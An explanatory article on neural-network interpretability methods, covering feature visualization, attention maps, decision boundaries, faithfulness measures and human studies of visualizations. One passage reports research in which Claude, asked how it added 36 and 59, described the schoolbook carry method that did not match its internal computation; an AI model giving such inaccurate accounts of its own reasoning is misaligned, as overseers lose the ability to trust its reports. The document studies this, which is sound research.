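# Feature visualization, attention maps and decision boundary analysis as explanations of model predictions

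## What it means to explain a prediction

Feature visualization, attention maps and decision boundary analysis are methods for explaining what a neural network does. A neural network is a program that learns a task by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes rules for the task, and the trained weights, which number in the billions in large networks, don't look like rules. Finding out why a network labeled a scan "cancer" or gave a loan application a low score therefore takes additional methods.

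The law sometimes requires an explanation for a prediction. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that US lenders who turn down a consumer must send a notice listing the principal reasons, and lenders now use models for which nobody can simply look up those reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) define explaining a prediction fairly modestly in *Why Should I Trust You?*, as presenting text or pictures that give a person a qualitative understanding of how parts of the input, such as words or image patches, relate to the model's output.

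### From input to prediction

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example photographs into "dog", "cat" and "crab". It receives a photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the activations of the previous layer. The unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the total. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the total is −2.0 and the function is a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result is about 0.12, which the unit passes to the next layer.

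The last layer produces one raw score for each class, the logit. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and crab become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is the class with the highest logit, which always has the highest probability. *Feature Visualization* (Distill, 2017) treats a logit as the evidence for one class and a probability as the likelihood of that class given all the evidence. The probability of "dog" can therefore rise while the dog logit stays the same, if the logits for cat and crab fall.

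Many explanation methods rely on the gradient, which lecture slides from Georgia Tech describe as how much the output will change for a small change in each element of the input. Programmers train a network using the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. To explain a trained network, they keep the weights fixed and take the gradient of a logit, or of some unit's activation, with respect to the input. In *What's Going On Inside My Model?*, a Stanford lecture, Katanforoosh takes the gradient of the dog score with respect to every pixel of a photograph. The result is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. Scoring the parts of an input this way is called gradient attribution. Because a gradient describes only small changes, a pixel can have a gradient near zero even if replacing it outright would change the score a good deal.

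Convolutional networks are the classic design for images. Each neuron connects only to a small region of the layer before it, according to course notes from Stanford University. The network slides one small grid of weights, called a filter, across the whole image to check for the same pattern everywhere. The resulting sheet of activations is called a channel, and "unit" can mean either a single neuron or a whole channel. Deeper neurons draw on larger parts of the image. In a network that Katanforoosh shows, a third-layer neuron covers about 80 by 80 pixels of a 256 by 256 image. First-layer filters in that network respond to edges, and some third-layer filters respond to faces.

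Today's language models use the transformer design, which can also handle images. A transformer represents each word, piece of a word or image patch as a list of numbers, and components called attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes attention weights, which are shares between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, and mixes information from the available positions in those proportions. (In models that generate text, only the current and earlier positions are available.) Many heads work side by side. BERT, an early language model, has 144 of them (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). People hoped to learn something by looking at attention weights because they depend on the input, whereas the wiring of a convolutional network fixes the region that a neuron draws on.

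### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's color, position or pose.

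An invented classifier with just two inputs has the same fault and fits on one line. Let x1 measure how wolf-like the animal's shape is and x2 how much snow there is in the background, both from 0 to 1. The score is

s = x1 + 3·x2 − 2

and the answer is "wolf" if s is above 0 and "husky" otherwise. One can think of s as the wolf logit minus the husky logit. The test photograph shows a husky in the snow, with x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.9. Its score is 0.2 + 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.9, so the answer is "wolf".

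### Three questions about a network

A formula this short leaves nothing more to explain. But if a network with millions of weights made the same mistake, people who asked for an explanation could want quite different things.

They might want to know what some part of the network responds to. Feature visualization addresses this by synthesizing an input that strongly activates a chosen unit. Katanforoosh imagines zoo staff who already trust a classifier to locate animals and now ask whether it has learned what a dog is. To answer them, one generates an image that makes the dog score as high as possible. For the wolf classifier, such an image might be mostly white ground.

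Someone might also ask which parts of the input the network took its information from. For a transformer, an attention map shows the attention weights over words or image patches. But knowing the location can leave open how the network used the information. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows saliency maps of one photograph for two classes, Siberian husky and transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. Attention maps have the same gap. A map with all its weight on the snow in a photograph does not show whether the snow raised or lowered the score for "wolf".

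A third person might ask what would have to be different for the answer to change, such as how much of the snow would have to be removed before the model labeled the husky correctly. Decision boundary analysis addresses this question. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two answers have equal scores, and the analysis measures how far an input lies from it and in which direction.

These methods also differ in scope. An attention map applies to a single input, so a new photograph yields a new map. A feature visualization describes a unit in general, without reference to any photograph the network has classified. *Feature Visualization* contrasts this with attribution, the study of which part of a given example made the network activate as it did. Decision boundary analysis can have either scope, since the boundary as a whole is a property of the model, while its distance from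 the husky photograph is specific to that photograph.

A finding about one prediction is easily mistaken for a finding about the model in general, and vice versa. A picture showing that a unit responds to snow does not establish that the unit affected the prediction for this husky. Similarly, an attention map shows what one head does on one photograph, which may differ from what it does on the next. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same distinction between local and global fidelity. Their method, LIME, fits a simple model to a classifier's behavior near one input, and they caution that features important there may not be important globally, or the reverse. To give users a view of the whole model, they show several explanations, chosen to cover as many important features as possible. Kadem and Zheng add that methods for explaining individual predictions can describe behavior without revealing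 the mechanism that produces it.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation of either scope can be wrong and still look excellent. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that faithfulness and plausibility should be distinguished. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

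Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. The researchers found parallel paths inside the network, one that estimates the sum and one that computes its exact last digit, which combine to give 95. When they asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method is valid, but it does not match the computation the researchers observed, though their tools capture only a fraction of the whole, even on short prompts. They suspect that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

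Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. In this case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

Asking people whether an explanation seems good measures its plausibility, so it will not reveal whether the explanation reflects how the model works. Better performance by users can also mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the content-word highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlighting reflected how the model worked.

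*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help people predict the model's answers to similar inputs. To test this, an observer sees the model's answer to a question, with or without the explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly different version. This avoids the problem in the punctuation example because the observer has to predict the model's answer, not the correct one. With the wolf classifier, an observer who has learned that the model relied on snow will correctly expect it to answer "husky" for the same dog on grass.

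Other tests delete parts of the input, and their results can conflict. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and the explanation is the single word "superb". If the probability is still 0.93 when only "superb" remains, the word is nearly enough to produce the prediction, and the explanation does well on sufficiency. If "superb" is deleted instead, and the review also contains "magnificent", the probability might only drop to 0.94. The explanation then does badly on comprehensiveness, which looks for a large drop. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Each can also disagree with a third measure, infidelity, which compares the changes in score that an explanation predicts with the changes that occur. They conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement with some choices left open,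 such as which altered inputs to compare, and that whoever picks a measure has to justify those choices for the intended use. A report that a method "is faithful" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

Researchers also disagree about how faithful an explanation must be. Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the model and make it superfluous. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which tenth, Rudin sees no reason to trust any of them. Rudin therefore wants high-stakes decisions left to models that people can understand directly. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that explanations are approximations and lose information. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, and to accept "sufficiently faithful" explanations where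 those are good enough in practice. They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone checks it. The two-input wolf classifier meets Rudin's standard, because its formula is its explanation. A large language model has no formula that a person could understand, so explanations of it can, at present, only be faithful to a degree.

Anthropic writes that transparency into a model's mechanisms allows people to check whether it is aligned with human values. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) takes alignment to mean behavior in line with human goals and values, particularly in unfamiliar or high-stakes settings, and calls for interpretability to be a design principle for achieving it. Do feature visualizations, attention maps and decision boundaries give people enough accurate information to check a model's alignment?

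## How feature visualizations are made and what they show

The simplest way to learn what a unit responds to is to search a collection of images for the ones that activate it most. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) instead used a computer to construct an image that maximizes the unit's activation. They called this method activation maximization, and most later feature visualization builds on it.

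### Climbing from noise

Let f(x) be the activation of the chosen unit on an image x. The search starts from an image of random pixels. The computer calculates the gradient of f with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises f, and repeats this until the activation hardly rises any more. Each step is

x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

where η is the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, take 1,000 such steps per image.

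The pixel values could grow forever, so Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step to the average length of the training images. (The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares.)

One can follow the search by hand on the two-input wolf classifier, whose score is s = x1 + 3·x2 − 2. Its gradient is (1, 3) everywhere. From the starting point (0.5, 0.5), where the score is 0, a step with η = 0.1 leads to (0.6, 0.8) and a score of 1.0. If one rescales the input to length 1 after each step, the search settles at about (0.316, 0.949), with a score of 1.16. This maximizer combines wolf and snow in a 1-to-3 ratio, the same as the weights. Erhan and colleagues note that for any unit in a network's first layer, the maximizer is a scaled copy of the unit's weights.

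In deeper layers the gradient changes from point to point, so the search can get stuck at a local maximum. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran it from nine random starting images for each unit. To their surprise, most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. But the images were tiny, either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or patches of photographs of 12 by 12. With patches of 20 by 20, the runs no longer converged on a single pattern.

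### Why the plain method produces noise

On a modern network and a full-sized image, the plain method produces an image that looks like television static. *Feature Visualization* describes the result as a kind of optical illusion for neural networks, full of meaningless high-frequency patterns that strongly activate the unit. In a high-frequency pattern, brightness changes from one pixel to the next, while in a low-frequency pattern, such as a clear sky, it changes slowly across the picture. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies.

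The design of convolutional networks causes part of the trouble. Many of their layers move a filter two or more pixels at a time, or keep only the largest activation in each small block. Some pixels then receive larger gradients than their neighbors, in a checkerboard pattern that builds up in the image over thousands of steps.

The number of pixels also matters. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and tiny changes to each of them that all push the activation the same way can add up to a large change without forming a shape. Zhu and Cangelosi connect this to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. *Feature Visualization* makes the same connection but says that the reasons the patterns form aren't fully understood.

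The static really does excite the unit, so it isn't an error in the search. It just reveals little about how the unit behaves on photographs. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty, called a regularizer, from the activation:

x* = argmax over x of [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

Here R(x) is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much that counts. The update rule becomes

x ← x + η · ∂[f(x) − λR(x)]/∂x

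Nobody has a formula for "looks natural", so every practical remedy relies on some assumption about what natural images are like.

### What each remedy assumes

A frequency penalty is based on the assumption that whatever the unit detects is fairly smooth. One version adds up the squared differences between neighboring pixels, so the row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3 and the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. If the penalty is weighted by λ = 0.5, the search favors the flickering row only if it raises the activation by over 1 more than the other row does. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. The penalty also applies to the edge in the second row, so it suppresses genuine edges along with the noise.

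Using random shifts and rotations relies on the assumption that a real feature survives a small movement. A dog's ear is still an ear three pixels to the left, but static often activates a neuron only when it lines up exactly with the network's filters. Before each optimization step, *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again.

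Another remedy changes how the computer represents the image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine, and a Fourier transform calculates each wave's strength (its magnitude) and position (its phase). The search adjusts these waves instead of pixels, scaled so that a step changes the broad ones more than the fine ones, on the assumption that the balance of frequencies in ordinary photographs is a good guide. The best possible image stays the same, but if the score has several peaks, the search may well reach a different one. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method mostly speeds up the search or mostly steers it, but reports that the pictures looked a lot better, especially when the method was combined with random shifts.

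The strongest remedy is to learn from data what images look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a second network, a generator G, which turns a short list of numbers y into a realistic image. They searched for the best list instead of the best pixels:

y* = argmax over y of [ f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

with λ = 0.005. The resulting pictures look almost like photographs. But this assumes that the generator can draw whatever the unit responds to, and that it adds nothing of its own. Neither is safe to assume. The generator drew human and animal faces badly, and the pictures got worse when the network under study differed in design from the one used to train the generator. Nguyen and colleagues also found no correlation between how strongly an image excited its neuron and how recognizable it was. A learned prior therefore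 makes the most attractive pictures while leaving it least clear which parts of them come from the network under study.

### MACO

By 2023 the Fourier method had stopped working on the newest networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) found that pictures synthesized for a vision transformer had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs have. It did not find this excess in pictures synthesized for older networks such as VGG.

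Their method, MACO, forbids the excess instead of penalizing it. It fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over the photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and lets the search change only the phases:

φ* = argmax over φ of the average of f(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))))

Here r is the list of fixed magnitudes, φ the phases, F⁻¹ the operation that turns waves back into pixels, and τ a random crop with added noise. The finished picture is F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ*)). The justification for fixing the magnitudes is that people in vision experiments recognized objects mainly by phase. MACO needs no λ or generator.

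Fel and colleagues tested the images on networks that had not been used to make them. When the images were synthesized from a residual network (ResNetV2), VGG16 assigned 90% of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 20% of those made with the older Fourier method. The gap was smaller for images synthesized from a vision transformer, at 50% compared with 30%. MACO also did better in a study with 174 people.

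In another experiment, Fel and colleagues removed MACO's transparency mask, which hides unimportant areas, and then the random crop and the noise. The logit rose from 5.1 to 11.7, while the pictures became less natural by both of their measures. The published pictures are therefore far from maximizing the logit. They produce a high logit only in comparison with other images that meet a chosen standard of naturalness. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that realism does not make a picture a good explanation, and that showing a spurious feature may require an image unlike any photograph.

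### VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of about 50 reference images, instead of maximizing an activation. The references are photographs of the class being visualized or, for a unit inside the network, the image patches that activate it most.

Suppose a channel detecting dog snouts has activations of 9, 1, 0 and 0 at four positions in a typical photograph. Activation maximization might well fill the generated image with snouts and produce 9, 9, 8 and 9. VITAL sorts both lists, compares them entry by entry and changes the generated image to shrink the differences, which removes the surplus snouts. For units inside the network, it also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target unit. Without this weighting, grass might appear in the image for a beak detector merely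 because birds often stand on grass.

To compare methods, Görgün and colleagues synthesized pictures of ImageNet classes and counted how often a classifier named the intended class. The classifiers were the network under study and CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text. DeepInversion, an earlier method, also makes its pictures match statistics of real images.

| Method | ResNet50 pictures, judged by ResNet50 | ResNet50 pictures, judged by CLIP | ViT-L-32 pictures, judged by ViT-L-32 | ViT-L-32 pictures, judged by CLIP |
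|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% | not applicable | not applicable |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 65.8% |

VITAL also did best overall in their studies with people. The MACO figures are surprisingly low, given that the search was increasing the logit in question. One MACO picture of a Maltese dog was classified as "silky terrier", with "coral reef" second. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, where six outside networks recognized between 82% and 97% of the MACO pictures made for ResNetV2. The networks and settings differed, so a method's performance evidently depends a good deal on such details.

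The comparison also favors VITAL because a method that receives 50 photographs of a candle should produce something that looks like a candle. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the references, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while ResNet50 still named the right class 99.9% of the time. Much of what makes the pictures recognizable must therefore come from the references. The result for agaric, a mushroom class, also suggests this. People could see a whole mushroom in the picture made without relevance weighting, but the weighted picture showed little besides the cap and its coloring, which is apparently what the network used. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the model's reasoning, and they leave the weighting out of their standard class pictures.

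The evidence for VITAL is stronger for units inside the network. Across 90 neurons of ResNet50, the VITAL pictures excited their neurons slightly more, on average, than the 50 ImageNet photographs that excited each neuron most. The Fourier and MACO pictures excited their neurons less than those photographs did, even though activation maximization is meant to produce the images that excite a neuron most.

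### Choosing a target

The picture depends on what f measures. If f is the activation of a single neuron, the pattern appears in the small region the neuron covers. If f is the sum of a channel's activations, the pattern can appear anywhere and often repeats across the image. To visualize a class, one can maximize its logit or its probability. *Feature Visualization* recommends the logit, which gave better pictures, perhaps because a probability also depends on the other classes.

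The target can also be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units. *Feature Visualization* reports that adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic. Random combinations often looked meaningful too, though less often than single neurons.

In some networks, single neurons are poor targets for feature visualization. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used gradients to find the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction, then ran MACO on their combined activation to produce an image. A ResNet-50 gave this image the same label as the original photograph 92% of the time, but a vision transformer did so only 11% of the time. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that represents the activations using a few features from a long list. With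 those features as targets, the transformer's figure rose to 99%, while the ResNet-50's fell to 83%. A picture of a transformer neuron may therefore look meaningless only because the neuron was the wrong target.

### Natural examples

Showing the natural examples that activate a unit most is still the main complement to synthesizing inputs. For language models, "feature visualization" usually means this method, because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed in small steps. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model and lists the passages that activate the unit most.

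Natural examples are hard to interpret because things occur together in them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a neuron responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, one cannot tell whether the grass matters. The snow in the wolf photographs poses the same problem. Their synthesized lawn mower came with grass, although nothing required it, which suggests that the network had learned to use the grass. This inference assumes that units process synthetic images and photographs in the same way, which a later section examines.

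Synthesis has the opposite weakness, since it usually yields one extreme example. For one GoogLeNet neuron, *Feature Visualization* shows a picture with eyes and downward curves, which looks like the top of a dog's head. The authors then synthesized several pictures at once, rewarding differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur seemed the better description. Natural examples supported this, including a spoon with a fur-like color and texture. For another neuron, the same procedure produced cats, foxes and cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and a single picture of it would have been misleading.

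Even a varied set of top examples covers only the strongest activations. According to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Nick Cammarata discovered that some neurons behave in distinctly different ways at medium and strong activations. Researchers have to look at natural examples from the whole activation range to notice this.

### From edges to parts of objects

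The best-known finding from these methods is that deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. Erhan and colleagues found early evidence of this in 2009. In one of their networks, trained on patches of photographs, the first layer responded to edges and deeper units responded to corners. In networks trained on digits, some third-layer units had maximizers that looked like distorted digits. They did not find units that responded to parts of objects, which would hardly fit in the 12-by-12-pixel photograph patches.

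Eight years later, *Feature Visualization* applied the improved method to GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The network's early layers responded to edges, and later ones to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) used these general visualizations of units to help explain predictions for individual photographs. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, they showed the most active channels as visualizations instead of numbers, including a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur. They then estimated how much each channel had contributed to the prediction by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the output changed with that activation.

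They had chosen GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and they were unsure whether a neuron keeps the same meaning from one image to the next. Zhu and Cangelosi have since reported a similar progression in MobileNet and ResNet50V2, and a looser one in a vision transformer, whose pictures go from fine textures to large, diffuse structures. But the evidence for this pattern consists largely of people describing what they see in the pictures, and people can easily see an eye or a petal in a swirl of color.

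### Multimodal neurons

In 2021 Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found units in CLIP that responded to much more than parts of objects. One responded to photographs of spiders, to an image of the written word "spider", and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or as a drawing. They called such units multimodal neurons. Neuroscientists had found a similar cell in the human brain, which responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. According to the paper's credits, the Spider-Man neuron was found in natural examples, not in a synthesized picture.

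A "finance" neuron in CLIP responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". If "finance" is the right description, dollar signs should push CLIP toward answers related to money, and the researchers did use them to make it classify a dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten words on paper fooled it similarly. A correct prediction about the model's errors is much better evidence for a description than a picture that happens to resemble it.

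The search also uncovered associations that would be undesirable in a deployed system. A "Middle East" neuron was associated with terrorism, and another neuron responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI suggested that such tools could help find these problems before they cause harm.

Failing to find a neuron for a concept is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that concept. CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighborhood, yet researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspect that the information is stored as a direction in activation space or in some more complicated structure. An auditor who searched the neurons one at a time could therefore miss information that the model has.

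### Synthesized images and the human brain

Activation maximization works on any model with a gradient, including one that predicts brain responses. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) started with fMRI recordings of activity throughout the brains of people watching film clips. They fed the same clips to Inception V3, an image classifier, and fitted a formula that predicts the brain responses from the network's activations. Then they synthesized images to maximize the predicted response of a chosen brain region, using random transformations and Fourier space as *Feature Visualization* does.

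The images for a region known to respond to faces contained parts of faces, and those for a region that responds to places looked like scenes. Shinkle and Lescroart then scanned two people while showing them images made for five regions. In each person, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to those made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant for three regions in one person and only for the face region in the other. In another experiment, they made images from the average predictions for four people and showed the images to four others. Three of the five regions responded significantly more to their own images.

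The sample is small, and the study compared each region's images with images made for other regions, so it does not show that synthesized images excite a region more than good photographs would. Still, the images came from a model's predictions, and several of those predictions matched responses in real brains, including those of people whose data were not used to make the images.

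## What people learn from feature visualizations

If a picture shows what a unit responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which other images will activate the unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to test this for units inside a network. Earlier studies with people had only tested explanations of a network's final decisions.

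### The two-choice trial

Participants saw nine reference images on the right that activated one channel of GoogLeNet very strongly, and nine on the left that activated it very weakly. Between the two sets were two new photographs (the query images), one from each extreme, and participants had to pick the one that activated the channel more. For example, if all the images on the right contained stripes, they should choose a zebra over a bowl of soup. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

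In some trials the reference images were synthetic, made with the method of *Feature Visualization*. In others they were ImageNet photographs, and some trials had no reference images. Ten people who knew convolutional networks completed trials for 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to half the time without reference images. Photographs also made them more confident and sped up their correct answers by 3.7 seconds on average.

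Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline for the synthetic images to beat. In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, the gap was even wider, at 72% accuracy with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. The ten experts in that group did not do significantly better than the others. In the first experiment, channels hand-picked for their clear visualizations were only slightly easier than random ones.

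One objection is that photographic references have an unfair advantage when the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images, which seems fair. But the main argument for synthesis was that it separates things that occur together, like a lawn mower and the grass under it. A participant in this experiment could pick the photograph with the lawn mower without knowing whether the mower or the grass activated the unit.

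### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which that distinction does matter. They started with a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. If the channel responds to dogs' faces, for example, covering the face should reduce the activation more than covering the lawn.

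The experiments involved 323 crowdworkers, with 50 in each of five conditions. Participants who saw synthetic images were right about 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, a mix of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch scored between 66% and 67%. Participants who saw no reference images scored 60%, presumably because people can often guess that the main object matters more than the background. The rule of choosing the copy with the main object visible reached 63%.

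Synthetic images raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points over what people could guess without them, and photographs raised it by nearly as much. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The task is limited because a square of fixed size may cover only part of what activates a channel, and people did better when the two copies differed more in activation.

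Fel and colleagues used a version of this task to compare their MACO pictures with the older Fourier ones, and the MACO pictures did better. A control group saw no visualizations, but no group saw natural examples, so the study doesn't show whether MACO pictures would do better than photographs.

### Larger networks and harder trials

Networks larger than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, might be easier to understand, because when a network has more units, fewer have to be polysemantic. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by running the two-choice trial on nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had learned from about 1 million images and others from 400 million. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000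 passed the quality checks.

With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every network. Neither a larger network nor a larger training set helped, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network on which the researchers tried both. (They tried only photographs on the vision transformers, for which they knew of no generally accepted way to synthesize images.)

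The 80% accuracy was measured on query images from the extreme ends of each unit's activation range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with slightly less extreme images, taken from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it was close to chance. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where they used only photographs as references. People had learned to recognize the images that activate a unit most, but had learned little about how it responds to most photographs, which activate it far less than the top 1% do.

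### Right answers without understanding

A participant can also answer correctly in the two-choice trial by sorting images by topic. If a unit responds to feathers, for instance, the participant only needs to notice that the strongly activating photographs mostly show birds.

People can also find the right answer by elimination. In one trial shown in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector. That is enough to answer correctly, although it is hard to tell from the strongly activating images what the unit does detect.

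They ran a control experiment to test how much this matters. They kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which carry little or no information about the unit. If the trial measured only understanding, accuracy should have fallen to 50%. Instead, 62 participants were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50, and 46 participants were right 53.6% of the time for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Both results are significantly above chance.

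The earlier scores are therefore inflated, by different amounts for different networks. In the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. But ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer is more than 26 points above its own, which reverses their order. Nobody has yet measured such baselines for the other seven networks, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

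People still did over 20 points better when the reference images were informative, so the earlier results are still useful despite the control experiment. Some of the advantage of photographs over synthetic images might come from elimination, since a photograph of corn has an obvious topic and a synthetic image often doesn't. But Borowski and colleagues also ran a version that rules out this kind of elimination, showing a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. People still did better with photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (about 65%).

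How well people understand the images depends on the choice of units as well. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) also describes the topic problem and adds a control for it. The study compared single neurons with directions found by a method that describes a layer's activations as sums of a few recurring patterns. Its 481 participants recognized what images had in common more reliably for directions than for neurons, especially in deeper layers. Of the two networks tested, ResNet50 was easier to understand than VGG16, but only when directions were used. Polysemantic neurons may therefore explain some of the low scores.

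### Pointing and describing

The main experiments in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, from May 2026, use features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. Participants see a MACO picture of a feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it is active in each photograph. They then either click where they expect the feature in a new photograph or describe the feature in words. Neither task has them choose between two images, so they cannot answer by elimination.

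To score a click, the researchers compute p, the share of pixels in the new photograph's heatmap with a value no higher than the clicked one, and p_μ, the same share for the average heatmap value. The score is

s = 0.5 · p / p_μ if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ) otherwise

If the average value p_μ is 0.70 and a participant clicks on a pixel with p = 0.85, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. Clicking on a pixel of average value gives 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance.

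The study tested six vision transformers and analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The two models called ViT were trained on labeled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on large, general collections of data so that people can adapt them to many tasks. In the table, agreement measures how similar in meaning people's descriptions of the same feature were, and confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5. For the second column of click scores, the heatmaps that determine the right answers were computed with a different method, HSIC.

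| Model | Click score | Click score with HSIC | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0% | 73.8% | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3% | 69.2% | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 72.2% | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6% | 72.4% | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 57.8% | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0% | 64.9% | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the model of the same size trained on labeled photographs. A model's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict how well people understood its features, but the locality of those features did. Locality is the extent to which a feature is active in one small area instead of all over the image, and it had a correlation of 0.91 with the click score.

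Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what the features were, which again shows that a plausible explanation may not be faithful.

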